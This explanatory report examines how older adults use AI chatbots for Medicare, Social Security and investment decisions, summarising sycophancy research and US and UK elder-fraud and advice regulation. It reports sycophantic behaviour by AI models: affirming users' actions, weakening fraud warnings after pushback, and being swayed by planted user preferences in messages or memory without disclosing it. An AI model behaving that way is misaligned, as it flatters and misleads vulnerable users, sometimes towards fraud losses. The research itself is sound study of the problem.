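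*The Potential of Generative AI to Support Medicare Decision Making* (Charness, Boot and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Google's Bard answered more than 90% of Medicare questions accurately. They did better than the average person on Medicare and much better than smart speakers such as Alexa. Bard has since become Gemini, and current models probably do better. But an earlier, similar test, *ChatGPT, What Is a Deductible?* (Langston, Charness and Boot, 2023), covered Medicare terminology and general knowledge. A chatbot that correctly defines a deductible may still be unable to tell someone whether a particular cardiologist accepts a particular plan.

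Human counsellors also have difficulty with questions about specific plans. For *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs*, Dugan, Peterson and colleagues (2025) sent mystery shoppers to the free counselling services that American states provide. Of 306 attempts, 39.9% failed, often because nobody rang back. Among shoppers who reached a counsellor, 94.3% got an accurate answer about the difference between traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage, but only 26.1% got an accurate answer about whether a specific clinician was in a plan's network. The chatbot studies used different questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, a chatbot answers immediately, which makes it a strong alternative for general questions when a counsellor may not call back.

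Social Security is difficult because the best age to claim depends on the household. Suppose a man would get $2,000 a month if he claimed at 67, his full retirement age. He would get $1,400 at 62 or $2,480 at 70. Waiting until 70 pays more in total than claiming at 62 only if he lives past about 80, so a chatbot might reasonably tell a man in poor health to claim early. But his widow can usually take over his payment if it is larger than hers, so his wife's health may matter more than his own, and he might not think to mention it.

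Kotlikoff, an economist who also runs a financial planning company, argues in *Beware of AI's Social Security "Advice"* that AI advice on Social Security is "worse than worthless" because the models learned from the financial industry's bad advice. His company gives him a financial interest in the answer. AARP made about 25 calls to the Social Security Administration's AI phone line, which sometimes couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. It also confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate payment for people with little money. AARP says the test wasn't scientific. The phone line may also work much less well than a leading chatbot.

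Researchers are beginning to build larger tests of how well chatbots know official rules. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) contains 22,066 questions about British government policy and services, with answers from the government's website. These answers need regular updating, because a correct answer about a benefit can become wrong the following April.

No published test appears to cover how well chatbots advise people on paying for care or leaving an inheritance. Advice that works for an inheritance can also make care harder to pay for. A widow might ask for a simple way to pass her house to her daughter, and a chatbot might suggest giving it away now. If she needs a nursing home three years later, that gift could leave her unable to pay for it by delaying help from Medicaid, the public programme that pays for long-term care for Americans with few assets. Medicaid generally checks for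 gifts made in the previous five years.

### Compared with a human adviser, or with nobody

Chatbots could improve on the help people get now even if their advice is imperfect. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that human advisers are often expensive and sometimes give poor advice, have conflicts of interest or commit misconduct. An adviser paid by commission earns more by selling a client a product than by telling her to leave her money where it is.

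Adviser fees are a large cost for someone with modest savings. A 1% fee on the teacher's $300,000 would be $3,000 a year, a quarter of the $12,000 she can spend under the 4% rule. In the even-spending plan, the fee lowers her return from 2% to 1% and her yearly spending from $15,400 to about $13,600. That is still more than $12,000, so an adviser who persuaded her to drop the 4% rule could be worth the fee. A chatbot with better instructions might do the same for almost nothing.

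Chatbot providers may develop their own conflicts of interest. GPT-5.2 named Vanguard products in 7% of its answers, though very few people had mentioned the company. Choukhmane and colleagues don't suggest that anyone paid for these mentions, but a provider that earns money from partner companies would have a reason to favour them.

For people who would otherwise get no help, the evidence is encouraging but weak. In a study that White reported for Money, people who used AI tools were 75% more likely to save for retirement than people who took no advice, and those who used both AI and a human planner were 254% more likely. This may be because people who are already keen to save are more likely to seek advice. The study was also of workers, while retirees usually need help with spending money rather than saving it.

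Andrew Lo, who co-wrote the study of heuristic collapse, thinks AI gives the best results when an informed, engaged person uses it as a collaborator, according to MIT Sloan. Many healthy 70-year-olds can do this, but a person with cognitive impairment may not be able to. A human adviser can ask about a pension the client forgot to mention, or notice that the client's story has changed since last year. An assistant with memory could in principle do both, but the studies of advice quality tested single answers to single requests.

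Choukhmane suggests seeing a human adviser perhaps twice a year and using a chatbot in between to help carry out the plan. The teacher's adviser could settle how much she should spend, whether she should buy an annuity and how she should prepare for care. She could then ask the chatbot whether this month's spending fits the plan, and she or her adviser can check the answer.

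## What happens when an agreeable assistant hears a bad plan?

An agreeable assistant can leave people more confident that they are right, but they may still be better off than if they had consulted no one. In an experiment covering 30 kinds of decision, people who talked to a mildly sycophantic chatbot gave slightly more accurate answers than people who talked to no one. Leading models also warn strongly about investment fraud when the user describes the scheme in full. The danger is probably greatest for someone who is already committed to a bad plan and leaves out the facts that would reveal the problem.

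### Why training rewards agreement

In one part of training, people compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to give scores that match these choices, and developers then adjust the assistant to produce answers with higher scores.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues that examined ratings collected by the AI company Anthropic. The study found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

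Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can turn a modest preference into a strong habit. Reward models commonly assume that:

chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose a user is mistaken, and raters pick the answer that agrees with him over the one that corrects him 60% of the time. The agreeing answer then scores about 0.41 higher. If those are the only two possible answers, training changes the odds of agreement like this:

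new odds = old odds × e^(β × 0.41) ≈ old odds × 1.5ᵝ

Here β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. If the model agreed with the mistaken user 30% of the time before training, it agrees 39% of the time after training with a β of 1, and 76% with a β of 5. If it agreed only 1% of the time before training, a β of 5 raises that to 7%.

These percentages are invented, but the pattern follows from the mathematics. Training on ratings adds the most sycophancy where the model was about equally likely to agree or disagree. A fund that promises 40% a year with no risk is probably near the 1% end, because so much of the training text about such promises calls them fraudulent. The question of whether a widow should lend her nephew $20,000 is much closer to the middle.

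In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to several changes that combined badly. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably favoured agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it early seemed to like it, so the company released it. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI said it would add one.

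### Agreement makes people surer

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that some studies of sycophancy count agreement with false statements, while others count approval of a user's actions or a failure to question how the user describes a situation. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

The best-known results are about how often models approve of what people have done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on more than 11,000 messages and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Some of the messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, and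 the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, which are now old, so current rates may differ.

Cheng and her co-authors then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, whose average age was 38. In one of them, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. People who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

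Many participants described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair". People who want a second opinion on a plan may therefore mistake the chatbot for an independent adviser when it has only repeated their own view. In another experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment.

The effects remained after adjustment for demographic traits, but the main article gives no separate results for older adults. The conflicts were personal rather than financial. Because everyone in the experiments received either affirmation or disapproval, the results can't show whether an affirming chatbot is worse than no chatbot.

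An assistant that agrees with people can mislead them even when everything it says is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people aged 18 to 82 to work out a hidden rule about numbers from examples. Suppose the rule is "even numbers" and someone guesses "numbers that go up by two". The examples 8, 10, 12 fit both, so they make him more confident without helping him find the rule. Only a sequence like 4, 18, 2 would show him that his guess is too narrow.

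People who saw random examples that fitted the rule discovered it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as people who got their examples from an ordinary GPT model. Yet the GPT group became slightly more confident over three rounds. The same could happen to the 78-year-old woman with $180,000 if she asked why her gardening friend's cryptocurrency fund might do well. The chatbot could give her five accurate reasons why cryptocurrencies have risen, and she would feel better informed without having learned anything about the friend.

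### Flattering advice can still help

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included the comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults with an average age of 42.7 each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Some were about money, such as how to split a sum between a savings account and a share fund, or how much tax someone owes.

For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning. They then either made their final choice right away or first chatted for about three minutes with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. In some of the chats, the researchers had instructed the model to help people feel confident in their leaning.

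Even without that instruction, the chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of its points favoured the user's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without a chat, the opposite of what we would expect if the chatbot had pushed them further in the direction they already favoured. On questions with a correct answer, the chat improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

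These effects are small, but 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result had expected the chatbot to push people apart. When the pair made the chatbot more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, though people still ended up no further apart than those who hadn't chatted with it.

The likely explanation is that 38% of the chatbot's points didn't favour the user's leaning, and some of these were new to the user. People who expect flattery can also discount it. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users did, which fits this explanation. Older adults use chatbots less, so they may be worse at discounting flattery, but this is an inference from frequency of use, not a finding about age.

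The two studies are compatible, because a sycophantic chatbot can be worse than one that tells people they are wrong and still be better than no chatbot. Their findings differ more on what users want, since people in this experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps most people like some agreement but dislike a lot of it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The ordinary version of their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

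It's less clear how well the result applies to an older person's savings. The experiment's payments were mostly a few dollars, and nobody was trying to deceive the participants. The default opening message also described each decision accurately, so the chatbot started with the relevant facts.

### Tests with fraudulent investments

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, tested whether an investor's enthusiasm would stop a chatbot from warning about fraud. He ran 3,360 conversations with seven models about 12 investments, and had 1,201 people play the adviser for comparison. The investor either asked for an honest assessment or phrased the request in a way that showed he was already keen to invest.

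| Investment | AI models that endorsed it at first | People who endorsed it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, such as a government bond fund | 44% | 78% |
| Medium risk, such as a peer-to-peer lending platform | 0.5% | 41% |
| Fraudulent | 0% | 13–14% |

Investors' enthusiasm made no practical difference to the models' warnings about fraudulent investments, which averaged 4.64 for keen investors and 4.57 for neutral ones on a scale from 0 to 5. The human advisers were ordinary members of the public, though more than three quarters scored high on a financial literacy scale. This is strong evidence in the chatbot's favour for someone who would otherwise ask a neighbour.

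Some models weakened their warnings later in the conversation, when the investor pushed back. GPT-4o mini, a small older model, lowered its warnings by an average of 2.3 points after one such message. In one conversation it dropped the warning and supplied a checklist for going ahead. GPT-4o and Llama weakened less, while Claude and Gemini gave slightly stronger warnings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a different fault. Before the investor pushed back, it warned well about obvious frauds but much less about ones that looked more credible.

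These results are consistent with how training on ratings works. If a model would almost never endorse an obvious fraud, a preference for agreement in the ratings has few endorsements to amplify. Another possible reason, Powdthavee suggests, is that developers give safety rules priority over helpfulness.

But every model in the test received a full description of the investment, including the signs of fraud. The woman writes only that a friend has done well in a fund. She doesn't mention that she has never met him, that he chose the trading platform, or that he has asked her to keep it private. A model that scores 4.6 on the full description might score far lower on hers, but the experiment didn't test incomplete descriptions.

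Information about a user's beliefs may sway a model more than open argument does. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about company accounts that had known answers. In some tests, the user rejected the model's answer, or rejected it and proposed a wrong one. In others, the user's message or a memory that the model looked up included invented details about the user's preferences and past behaviour that pointed towards a wrong answer.

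| Correct answers | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added information | 87% | 89% | 83% |
| User rejects the answer | 91% | 83% | 71% |
| User proposes a wrong answer | 87% | 69% | 71% |
| Misleading preferences in the message | 49% | 55% | 24% |
| Misleading preferences in memory | 79% | 73% | 39% |

GPT-5.2 stuck to its answers when the user argued but lost nearly half its accuracy when the user's message included misleading preferences. When the models answered incorrectly, they usually didn't mention that the user's preferences had influenced the answer. The researchers work for Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. They designed the preferences to mislead, so ordinary users would probably cause fewer errors. None of the questions involved personal advice.

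Still, the memory result matters for assistants that store what people tell them about their money. A man who once told his assistant that he trusts gold and distrusts banks may for years get answers that favor gold over banks, with no sign that his old remark is the reason. In its account of the 2025 update, OpenAI also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

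The evidence from ordinary use is more encouraging. The GPT-5.2 advice that Choukhmane and colleagues studied didn't simply endorse what people were already doing, but most of those people asked open questions and weren't seeking approval of a particular scheme.

### A chatbot built to correct mistaken beliefs

The most hopeful evidence comes from *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, for which Ross, So and Lo (2026) at MIT built a chatbot to argue against users' mistaken beliefs about money. They instructed GPT-4o to act as a financial expert and gave it finance professors' explanations of ten common misconceptions. Some were about predicting markets from past performance, and others were about diversification or hidden costs.

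Participants rated their agreement with each statement on a scale from −100 to 100, without knowing that the statements were misconceptions. They explained why they found their top-rated statement convincing, discussed it with the chatbot, and then rated it again.

In the first study, which analysed 239 people, agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with a neutral statement that people had also discussed with a chatbot. Those who came back at least ten days later still showed the change. On average, people moved towards the midpoint between agreeing and disagreeing, which suggests that the chatbot weakened the belief without simply overwhelming them.

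The second study, with 721 people, compared four activities:

| Activity | Average change in belief, compared with the unrelated task | Held the belief more strongly afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to correct the belief | 49 points weaker | about 8% |
| Chatbot told only to discuss the belief | no detectable change | 27.6% |
| Writing down reasons for the belief | no detectable change | about 20% |
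| Unrelated task | – | 10.8% |

After talking to the chatbot that only discussed the belief, more than a quarter of people were at least five points surer of it. The average didn't change, so others must have become less sure. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o answered inconsistently. When the researchers asked it several times whether it agreed with each misconception, its answers to some ranged from agreement to disagreement. Zaino reports in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* that So also blames the sycophancy of ordinary chatbots.

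The 49-point figure may overstate the correcting chatbot's effect. Only its users had a conversation of several turns, so they spent longer on the subject than people whose chatbot merely discussed the belief. The researchers also excluded 24% of the correcting group and at most 5% of the others, mainly because only the correcting group had to stay on topic. But even if none of the excluded people had shifted at all, the average shift would still have been large, at about 37 points.

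An undirected chatbot hardened some beliefs here, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary one moderated people's choices. The study designs may explain the difference. The MIT team picked the misconception each person held most strongly and first asked for reasons in its favour, while Conlon and Schwardmann gave people unfamiliar problems on which they had only a leaning. A person who has held onto a bad plan for two months is probably more like the MIT participants.

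People who knew less about finance changed their beliefs more, partly because they found the chatbot more credible. This helps them if the chatbot is right, but they might be equally easy to convince of something false. In the third study, with 289 people, explanations well below a person's level of financial knowledge corrected the belief by about 29 points less than explanations at the right level. People found the simple explanations less convincing and the chatbot less competent. Simplifying every answer for older users could therefore make warnings less effective for those who know a lot about money.

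All the participants were full-time workers aged 25 to 65, so the studies included no retirees and probably few people with any cognitive impairment. The studies also measured what people said they believed rather than what they did with their money. A belief that past winners keep winning may be easier to correct than trust in an affectionate friend, because giving up the friend means losing company as well as an investment. But Ross and colleagues cite an experiment on conspiracy theories, which people can also be strongly attached to. Short AI conversations weakened belief in them by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months.

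### When several protections fail at once

A bad plan goes ahead only if the user doesn't catch the problem and the assistant doesn't stop them. Let *c* be the chance that the user catches it alone, *d* the chance that the assistant challenges the plan, and *h* the chance that the user heeds the challenge. Then:

chance that the plan goes ahead = (1 − *c*) × (1 − *d* × *h*)

The figures in this table are invented to show how the three chances combine:

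| Situation | *c* | *d* | *h* | Plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.4 | – | – | 60% |
| Assistant usually challenges the plan | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 31% |
| User leaves out the warning signs | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 46% |
| Reassurance also makes the user less watchful | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 61% |
| User also heeds half as many challenges | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 70% |

An assistant that challenges the plan 80% of the time nearly halves the risk. If the user leaves out the warning signs, the assistant still helps, but much less. If its reassurance also halves the user's chance of catching the problem alone, the user is slightly worse off than with no assistant.

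How often the assistant challenges the plan, *d*, matters most here. With *d* at 0.8 and *h* at 0.6, the plan would go ahead 52% of the time even if reassurance stopped the user from catching any problems alone (*c* = 0), which is still better than having no assistant. With *d* at 0.4, the assistant does harm once *c* falls below about 0.21.

Averages can also hide who is at risk. Suppose half of users are aware of their limits, catch 70% of bad plans and heed 90% of challenges. The other half are unaware, catch 10% and heed 30%. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.6, but with *d* at 0.8 the plan goes ahead 38% of the time instead of 31%. The figure is 8% for aware users and 68% for unaware ones. A developer who looked only at the average user would think the assistant worked fairly well for everyone.

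Cognitive decline could lower all three chances together. Someone with poor judgment catches fewer bad plans. Someone with poor memory may forget to tell the assistant that the friend has already asked for money twice, so the assistant has less reason to object. A person who hasn't noticed her own decline may see no reason to accept an objection, or may accept it and forget it a few days later.

Some evidence points the other way. In one of the moral dilemmas Tamura and colleagues tested, older people with lower cognitive scores were more likely to yield to a chatbot's counterargument, so impaired users might heed challenges more often, at least at first. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that when an AI's explanations were misleading, trust in it fell most among people aged 65 and over, who relied more on their own knowledge, although the study included few people of that age. Healthy older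 people may therefore be quite good at spotting bad advice on subjects they know.

People may also tell a chatbot things they would hide from a human adviser. Zaino describes another study by So and two colleagues in which people were reluctant to tell a financial adviser about frivolous spending because they feared being judged. An older man who is ashamed of his online girlfriend might mention her to an assistant before he told his bank, giving the assistant a better chance of noticing the fraud.

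No published study appears to have measured all three chances in the same people, with or without cognitive impairment. Powdthavee's results suggest that *d* is close to 1 for obvious frauds that the user describes in full. A study could fairly easily test how far *d* falls when an older person tells the story in her own words and leaves out details.

### Two real cases

A case from Singapore shows that a clear warning can fail. AsiaOne's *Elderly man loses $70k to fake 'AI Robot' investment scheme* (2026) describes a 68-year-old who put about $40,000 (presumably Singapore dollars) into a product called "AI Robot" in November 2025. His projected returns rose quickly, but he had trouble withdrawing the money. Under pressure to invest more, he tried to borrow from his son, who told him it was a scam. He lost $70,000 in all.

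The son knew his father and gave the right answer, so in the formula *d* was 1 and *h* was 0. The article mentions no chatbot adviser and no cognitive impairment. A chatbot might have done better than the son because less pride would have been at stake, or it might have been easier to ignore.

The other case concerns belief rather than money. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a cognitively impaired man who had died after setting out to meet a chatbot persona created by Meta, the owner of Facebook. His death shows that a person with impairment may act on a conversation with a chatbot in ways that most users wouldn't, although one case can't show how common such beliefs are. Almost all participants in the experiments on sycophancy were people without such impairment.

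## Which laws and regulators protect older people who use AI for money?

Banks, brokers and financial advisers have legal duties to older customers, which still apply when they use AI. Companies that offer general-purpose chatbots usually have no equivalent duties. An older person who acts on a chatbot's answer therefore gets most of her legal protection from the firm that moves her money. That protection covers fraud and exploitation much better than it covers bad advice.

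### What American firms can do about a suspicious payment

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, oversees it. FINRA's Rule 2165 lets a firm place a temporary hold on a payment or trade while it checks for exploitation. The rule covers customers aged 65 and over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes can't protect their own interests because of a mental or physical impairment.

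Suppose the 78-year-old woman whose gardening friend recommends a cryptocurrency fund kept her $180,000 with a broker and asked to send it all to an unfamiliar trading platform. If the firm reasonably believed someone was exploiting her, it could hold the payment for an initial 15 to 25 business days, then for another 30 once it had reported the case to a state agency or a court. The maximum is 55 business days, or eleven weeks, unless an agency asks for longer, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026).

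The rule doesn't require a firm to act. It applies only when the firm suspects exploitation, so a broker couldn't use it just because a customer had memory problems or planned to follow poor advice from a chatbot.

Under FINRA Rule 4512, brokers must make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, someone the customer chooses in advance for the firm to call if it suspects exploitation or impairment. The contact gets no power over the account. If the firm places a hold because it suspects exploitation, it must normally tell the trusted contact, unless it suspects that person of being involved.

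In a 2024 survey by FINRA's charitable foundation, 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. Few of those without a contact seem to have refused to name one, since 81% didn't remember a firm asking. Of the same group, 49% said they would be willing to name someone, and if they all did, about 68% of investors would have a contact.

The Senior Safe Act, a federal law from 2018, protects financial firms and their trained staff from liability if they report suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over to the authorities in good faith and with reasonable care. It covers banks, credit unions, insurers, brokers and investment advisers. The Act doesn't require them to report anything, and it gives them no power to stop a payment. An AI company that isn't one of these firms gets no protection from the Act, so it might hesitate to report a scam it noticed in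 a user's chats for fear that the user would sue.

The woman's savings are in a bank account, which FINRA's hold rule doesn't cover. Whether her bank could freeze a payment depends largely on state law and its contract with her. At the end of September 2026, Pennsylvania's Senate approved a bill that would let bank staff freeze transactions if they believe fraudsters are targeting an elderly person, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Senate OKs bill allowing banks to freeze senior fraud* (2026). The bill would also require banks to alert the police and protective services in some cases, including when the victim has diminished cognitive capacity.

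Congress has been closing a similar gap for money held directly with mutual fund companies. Almazora (2026) reports in *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions* that the Senate unanimously approved the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act on 18 November, after the House passed it by 414 votes to 2. Funds that opt in could delay a suspicious withdrawal for 15 business days, and for 10 more if they confirmed the exploitation. They would have to ask customers to name a trusted contact.

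### Holds of up to 29 weeks

On 13 August 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the SEC to approve longer holds for older and impaired customers, as well as a shorter "speed bump" for customers of any age. The table compares these proposals with the current rule and the mutual fund bill.

| Rule | Customers covered | Longest hold, unless an authority extends it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2165 now | 65 and over, or impaired | 55 business days (11 weeks) | In force |
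| Rule 2165 if amended | 65 and over, or impaired | 145 business days (29 weeks) | Before the SEC |
| Proposed Rule 2166 | Any adult | 10 business days (2 weeks) | Before the SEC |
| Financial Exploitation Prevention Act | Mutual fund investors 65 and over, or impaired | 25 business days (5 weeks) | Awaiting the president's signature on 19 November |

Public comment on FINRA's proposals closed on 30 September. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced a decision, and by law it has up to 240 days after publishing a proposal to decide.

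FINRA's main reason for longer holds is that investigations outlast the current limit. In its 2020 survey of firms, about 53% said they had been unable to resolve a case within 25 business days, and FINRA estimates that about 28% had cases that took more than 50. The national association for adult protective services, the state and local agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults, told FINRA that financial cases can take longer than a year. Some agencies don't answer a firm's request for an update before the hold runs out.

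The American Securities Association, a trade group, objected to FINRA's first draft in March. *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (InvestmentNews, 2026) quotes the group's president, Chris Iacovella, who wanted firms to be able to step in without "months-long freezes" for investors who had done nothing wrong.

FINRA accepts that holds have drawbacks, but says it can't estimate how large they are. Customers may miss an investment or a deadline, resent the loss of autonomy, or move their money elsewhere. Under safeguards FINRA has added, a firm could make each extension past 55 business days only if it had followed up with the agency, received no answer, and still reasonably believed that someone was exploiting the customer. Firms that restrict a whole account would also have to let ordinary payments such as regular bills go through.

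The objection is strongest when the firm's suspicion is wrong. Suppose an 82-year-old wants to give her grandson $70,000 towards a house, and her broker wrongly suspects him of pressuring her. He could lose the house within weeks. Under the proposal, she might wait nearly seven months because an overworked agency hadn't replied, even though the lack of a reply isn't evidence against him. FINRA publishes no figure for how often firms hold honest payments, so it is hard to judge whether the longer limit is worth it.

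The 10-day delay inconveniences an honest customer much less. FINRA first proposed five days, but doubled it after firms and investor advocates asked for more time to investigate and perhaps meet the customer in person. The aim is to talk to the customer away from the fraudster, though this may not change the customer's mind.

These rules apply whether or not a chatbot was involved. If a chatbot helped the woman open an account on the fake platform, a hold gives someone else a chance to find out who recommended it.

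### What the Consumer Duty requires of British firms

Britain relies more on broad duties. The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, help customers pursue their financial goals, and communicate in a way customers can understand.

The FCA's 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers has no age threshold. It describes a vulnerable customer as someone especially susceptible to harm because of personal circumstances such as poor health, bereavement, low savings or weak financial skills. A bank might treat a recently widowed 60-year-old as vulnerable, but not her healthy 85-year-old neighbour. This fits the evidence on ageing better than a fixed cut-off at 65, because abilities vary so much among people of the same age. But it works only if the bank notices the problem, and many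 people can't tell the bank about their decline because they don't notice it themselves.

British banks also have less time to hold a payment. If they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, they can delay a transfer until the end of the fourth business day after the customer's instruction.

The FCA doesn't plan extra regulations for AI and is relying on its existing rules. A bank remains responsible for what its AI assistant tells customers, even if another company built the model, according to *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026).

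In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor AI practice (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). Poor practice includes tools that exclude vulnerable consumers, serve no clear need or can do less than the firm claims (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). The examples create no new requirements, but a firm that ignored them would find it harder to argue that it had met the Consumer Duty.

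The Duty is harder to apply when an agent acts for a customer with little supervision. Kirk and colleagues explain that an agent may make many small decisions over time, and that harm could occur before the customer notices. Consent given only at the start may therefore not be enough.

Progressive cognitive decline would make this problem worse. Suppose a man of 74 lets his bank's AI agent move spare cash into investments every month. By 79 he has dementia and no longer knows that the agent exists. The bank can prove that he agreed five years ago, but not that he understands the arrangement now. Asking him again every year would help, though the bank would need a way to tell whether he understood the question or agreed out of politeness.

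### Is a chatbot's answer regulated advice in Britain?

The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that don't. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA says general-purpose chatbots fall outside it, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside. A company outside the perimeter doesn't have to follow the Consumer Duty, and its users can't take complaints about its answers to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms for free.

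Many people don't know that they would have no formal route to redress if a general-purpose AI tool gave them advice on investment options. In the FCA's April survey, only 40% correctly said so when asked about this scenario. About 26% trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice.

The FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), led by executive director Sheldon Mills, on 6 July. The review found the overall framework sound but raised concerns about general-purpose tools that shape financial decisions without clear oversight. It made seven recommendations to the FCA's board. The first was to "secure and adapt" the regulatory perimeter.

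Mills asked the FCA to study how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt before any change to the regulatory perimeter, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). He asked for the study within three to six months, which makes it due by early January 2027. The FCA would then change its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

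The FCA seems to have already ruled out a large change to its remit. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026) on 19 October. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports that she said the answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear. She asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, but set no deadline.

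Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator wouldn't advocate a change in the law on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The study is therefore most likely to result in new guidance or no change.

Disclaimers could correct the mistaken belief that an ombudsman will help if AI advice is bad, but they may do much less to stop people from relying on that advice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that advice came from an AI didn't weaken its effect. A cognitively impaired user might also forget a disclaimer before acting on the advice.

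The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in financial services. Firms must communicate transparently, according to *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026). The FCA can enforce its rules against a bank, but it has much less power over a technology company whose activities it does not regulate.

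The distinction between general-purpose and purpose-built tools may not last. If OpenAI launched ChatGPT's account-linked finance feature in Britain, the FCA would have to decide which kind of tool the feature was.

### The argument that chatbots already need authorisation

Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's position deserves serious scrutiny. To test it, he and his colleagues asked several widely available AI models for specific financial advice. He accepts that the law here is complicated.

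British law regulates advice to an investor on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, if the adviser gives it by way of business. "You should move your pension into this fund" counts because it recommends a particular investment, while "Shares usually beat cash over 20 years" is too general. If a company has no authorisation at all, its advice can count even when it isn't tailored to the person's circumstances.

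A chatbot provider could argue that it sells access to software and isn't in the business of advising on investments, that the user controls the conversation, or that a disclaimer makes it clear that the answers aren't advice. A court may not give the disclaimer much weight if the answer is a plain recommendation. No British court appears to have ruled on the question.

Giving regulated advice without authorisation is a crime, and investments made because of that advice can be undone. In *Adams v Options* (2021), the Court of Appeal let a man unwind a pension he had opened on the advice of an unauthorised firm, even though the pension provider was authorised. If chatbot answers counted as regulated advice, some people who bought investments because of them might be able to get their money back from the firm that sold the product. The firm would argue that it didn't know about the chatbot,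 and the court can take this into account. Banks and investment platforms therefore have a reason to want it settled whether chatbot answers count as regulated advice.

### American law on investment advice

The United States has no single boundary between regulated and unregulated financial activities. The closest equivalent for investments is the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which covers anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, about securities such as shares, bonds and funds. Advisers under the Act must put their clients' interests first, and most must register with the SEC or a state.

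A chatbot that recommends a fund to a paying subscriber seems to fit much of this definition. Providers' best defence may be the Act's exclusion for publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that this exclusion protected a man who sold investment newsletters, because he sent every subscriber the same general commentary. An assistant that reads a retiree's accounts and tells her which fund to sell gives much more personal advice, so the argument for treating it as an adviser is stronger than it was for a newsletter, though no court appears to have decided the point.

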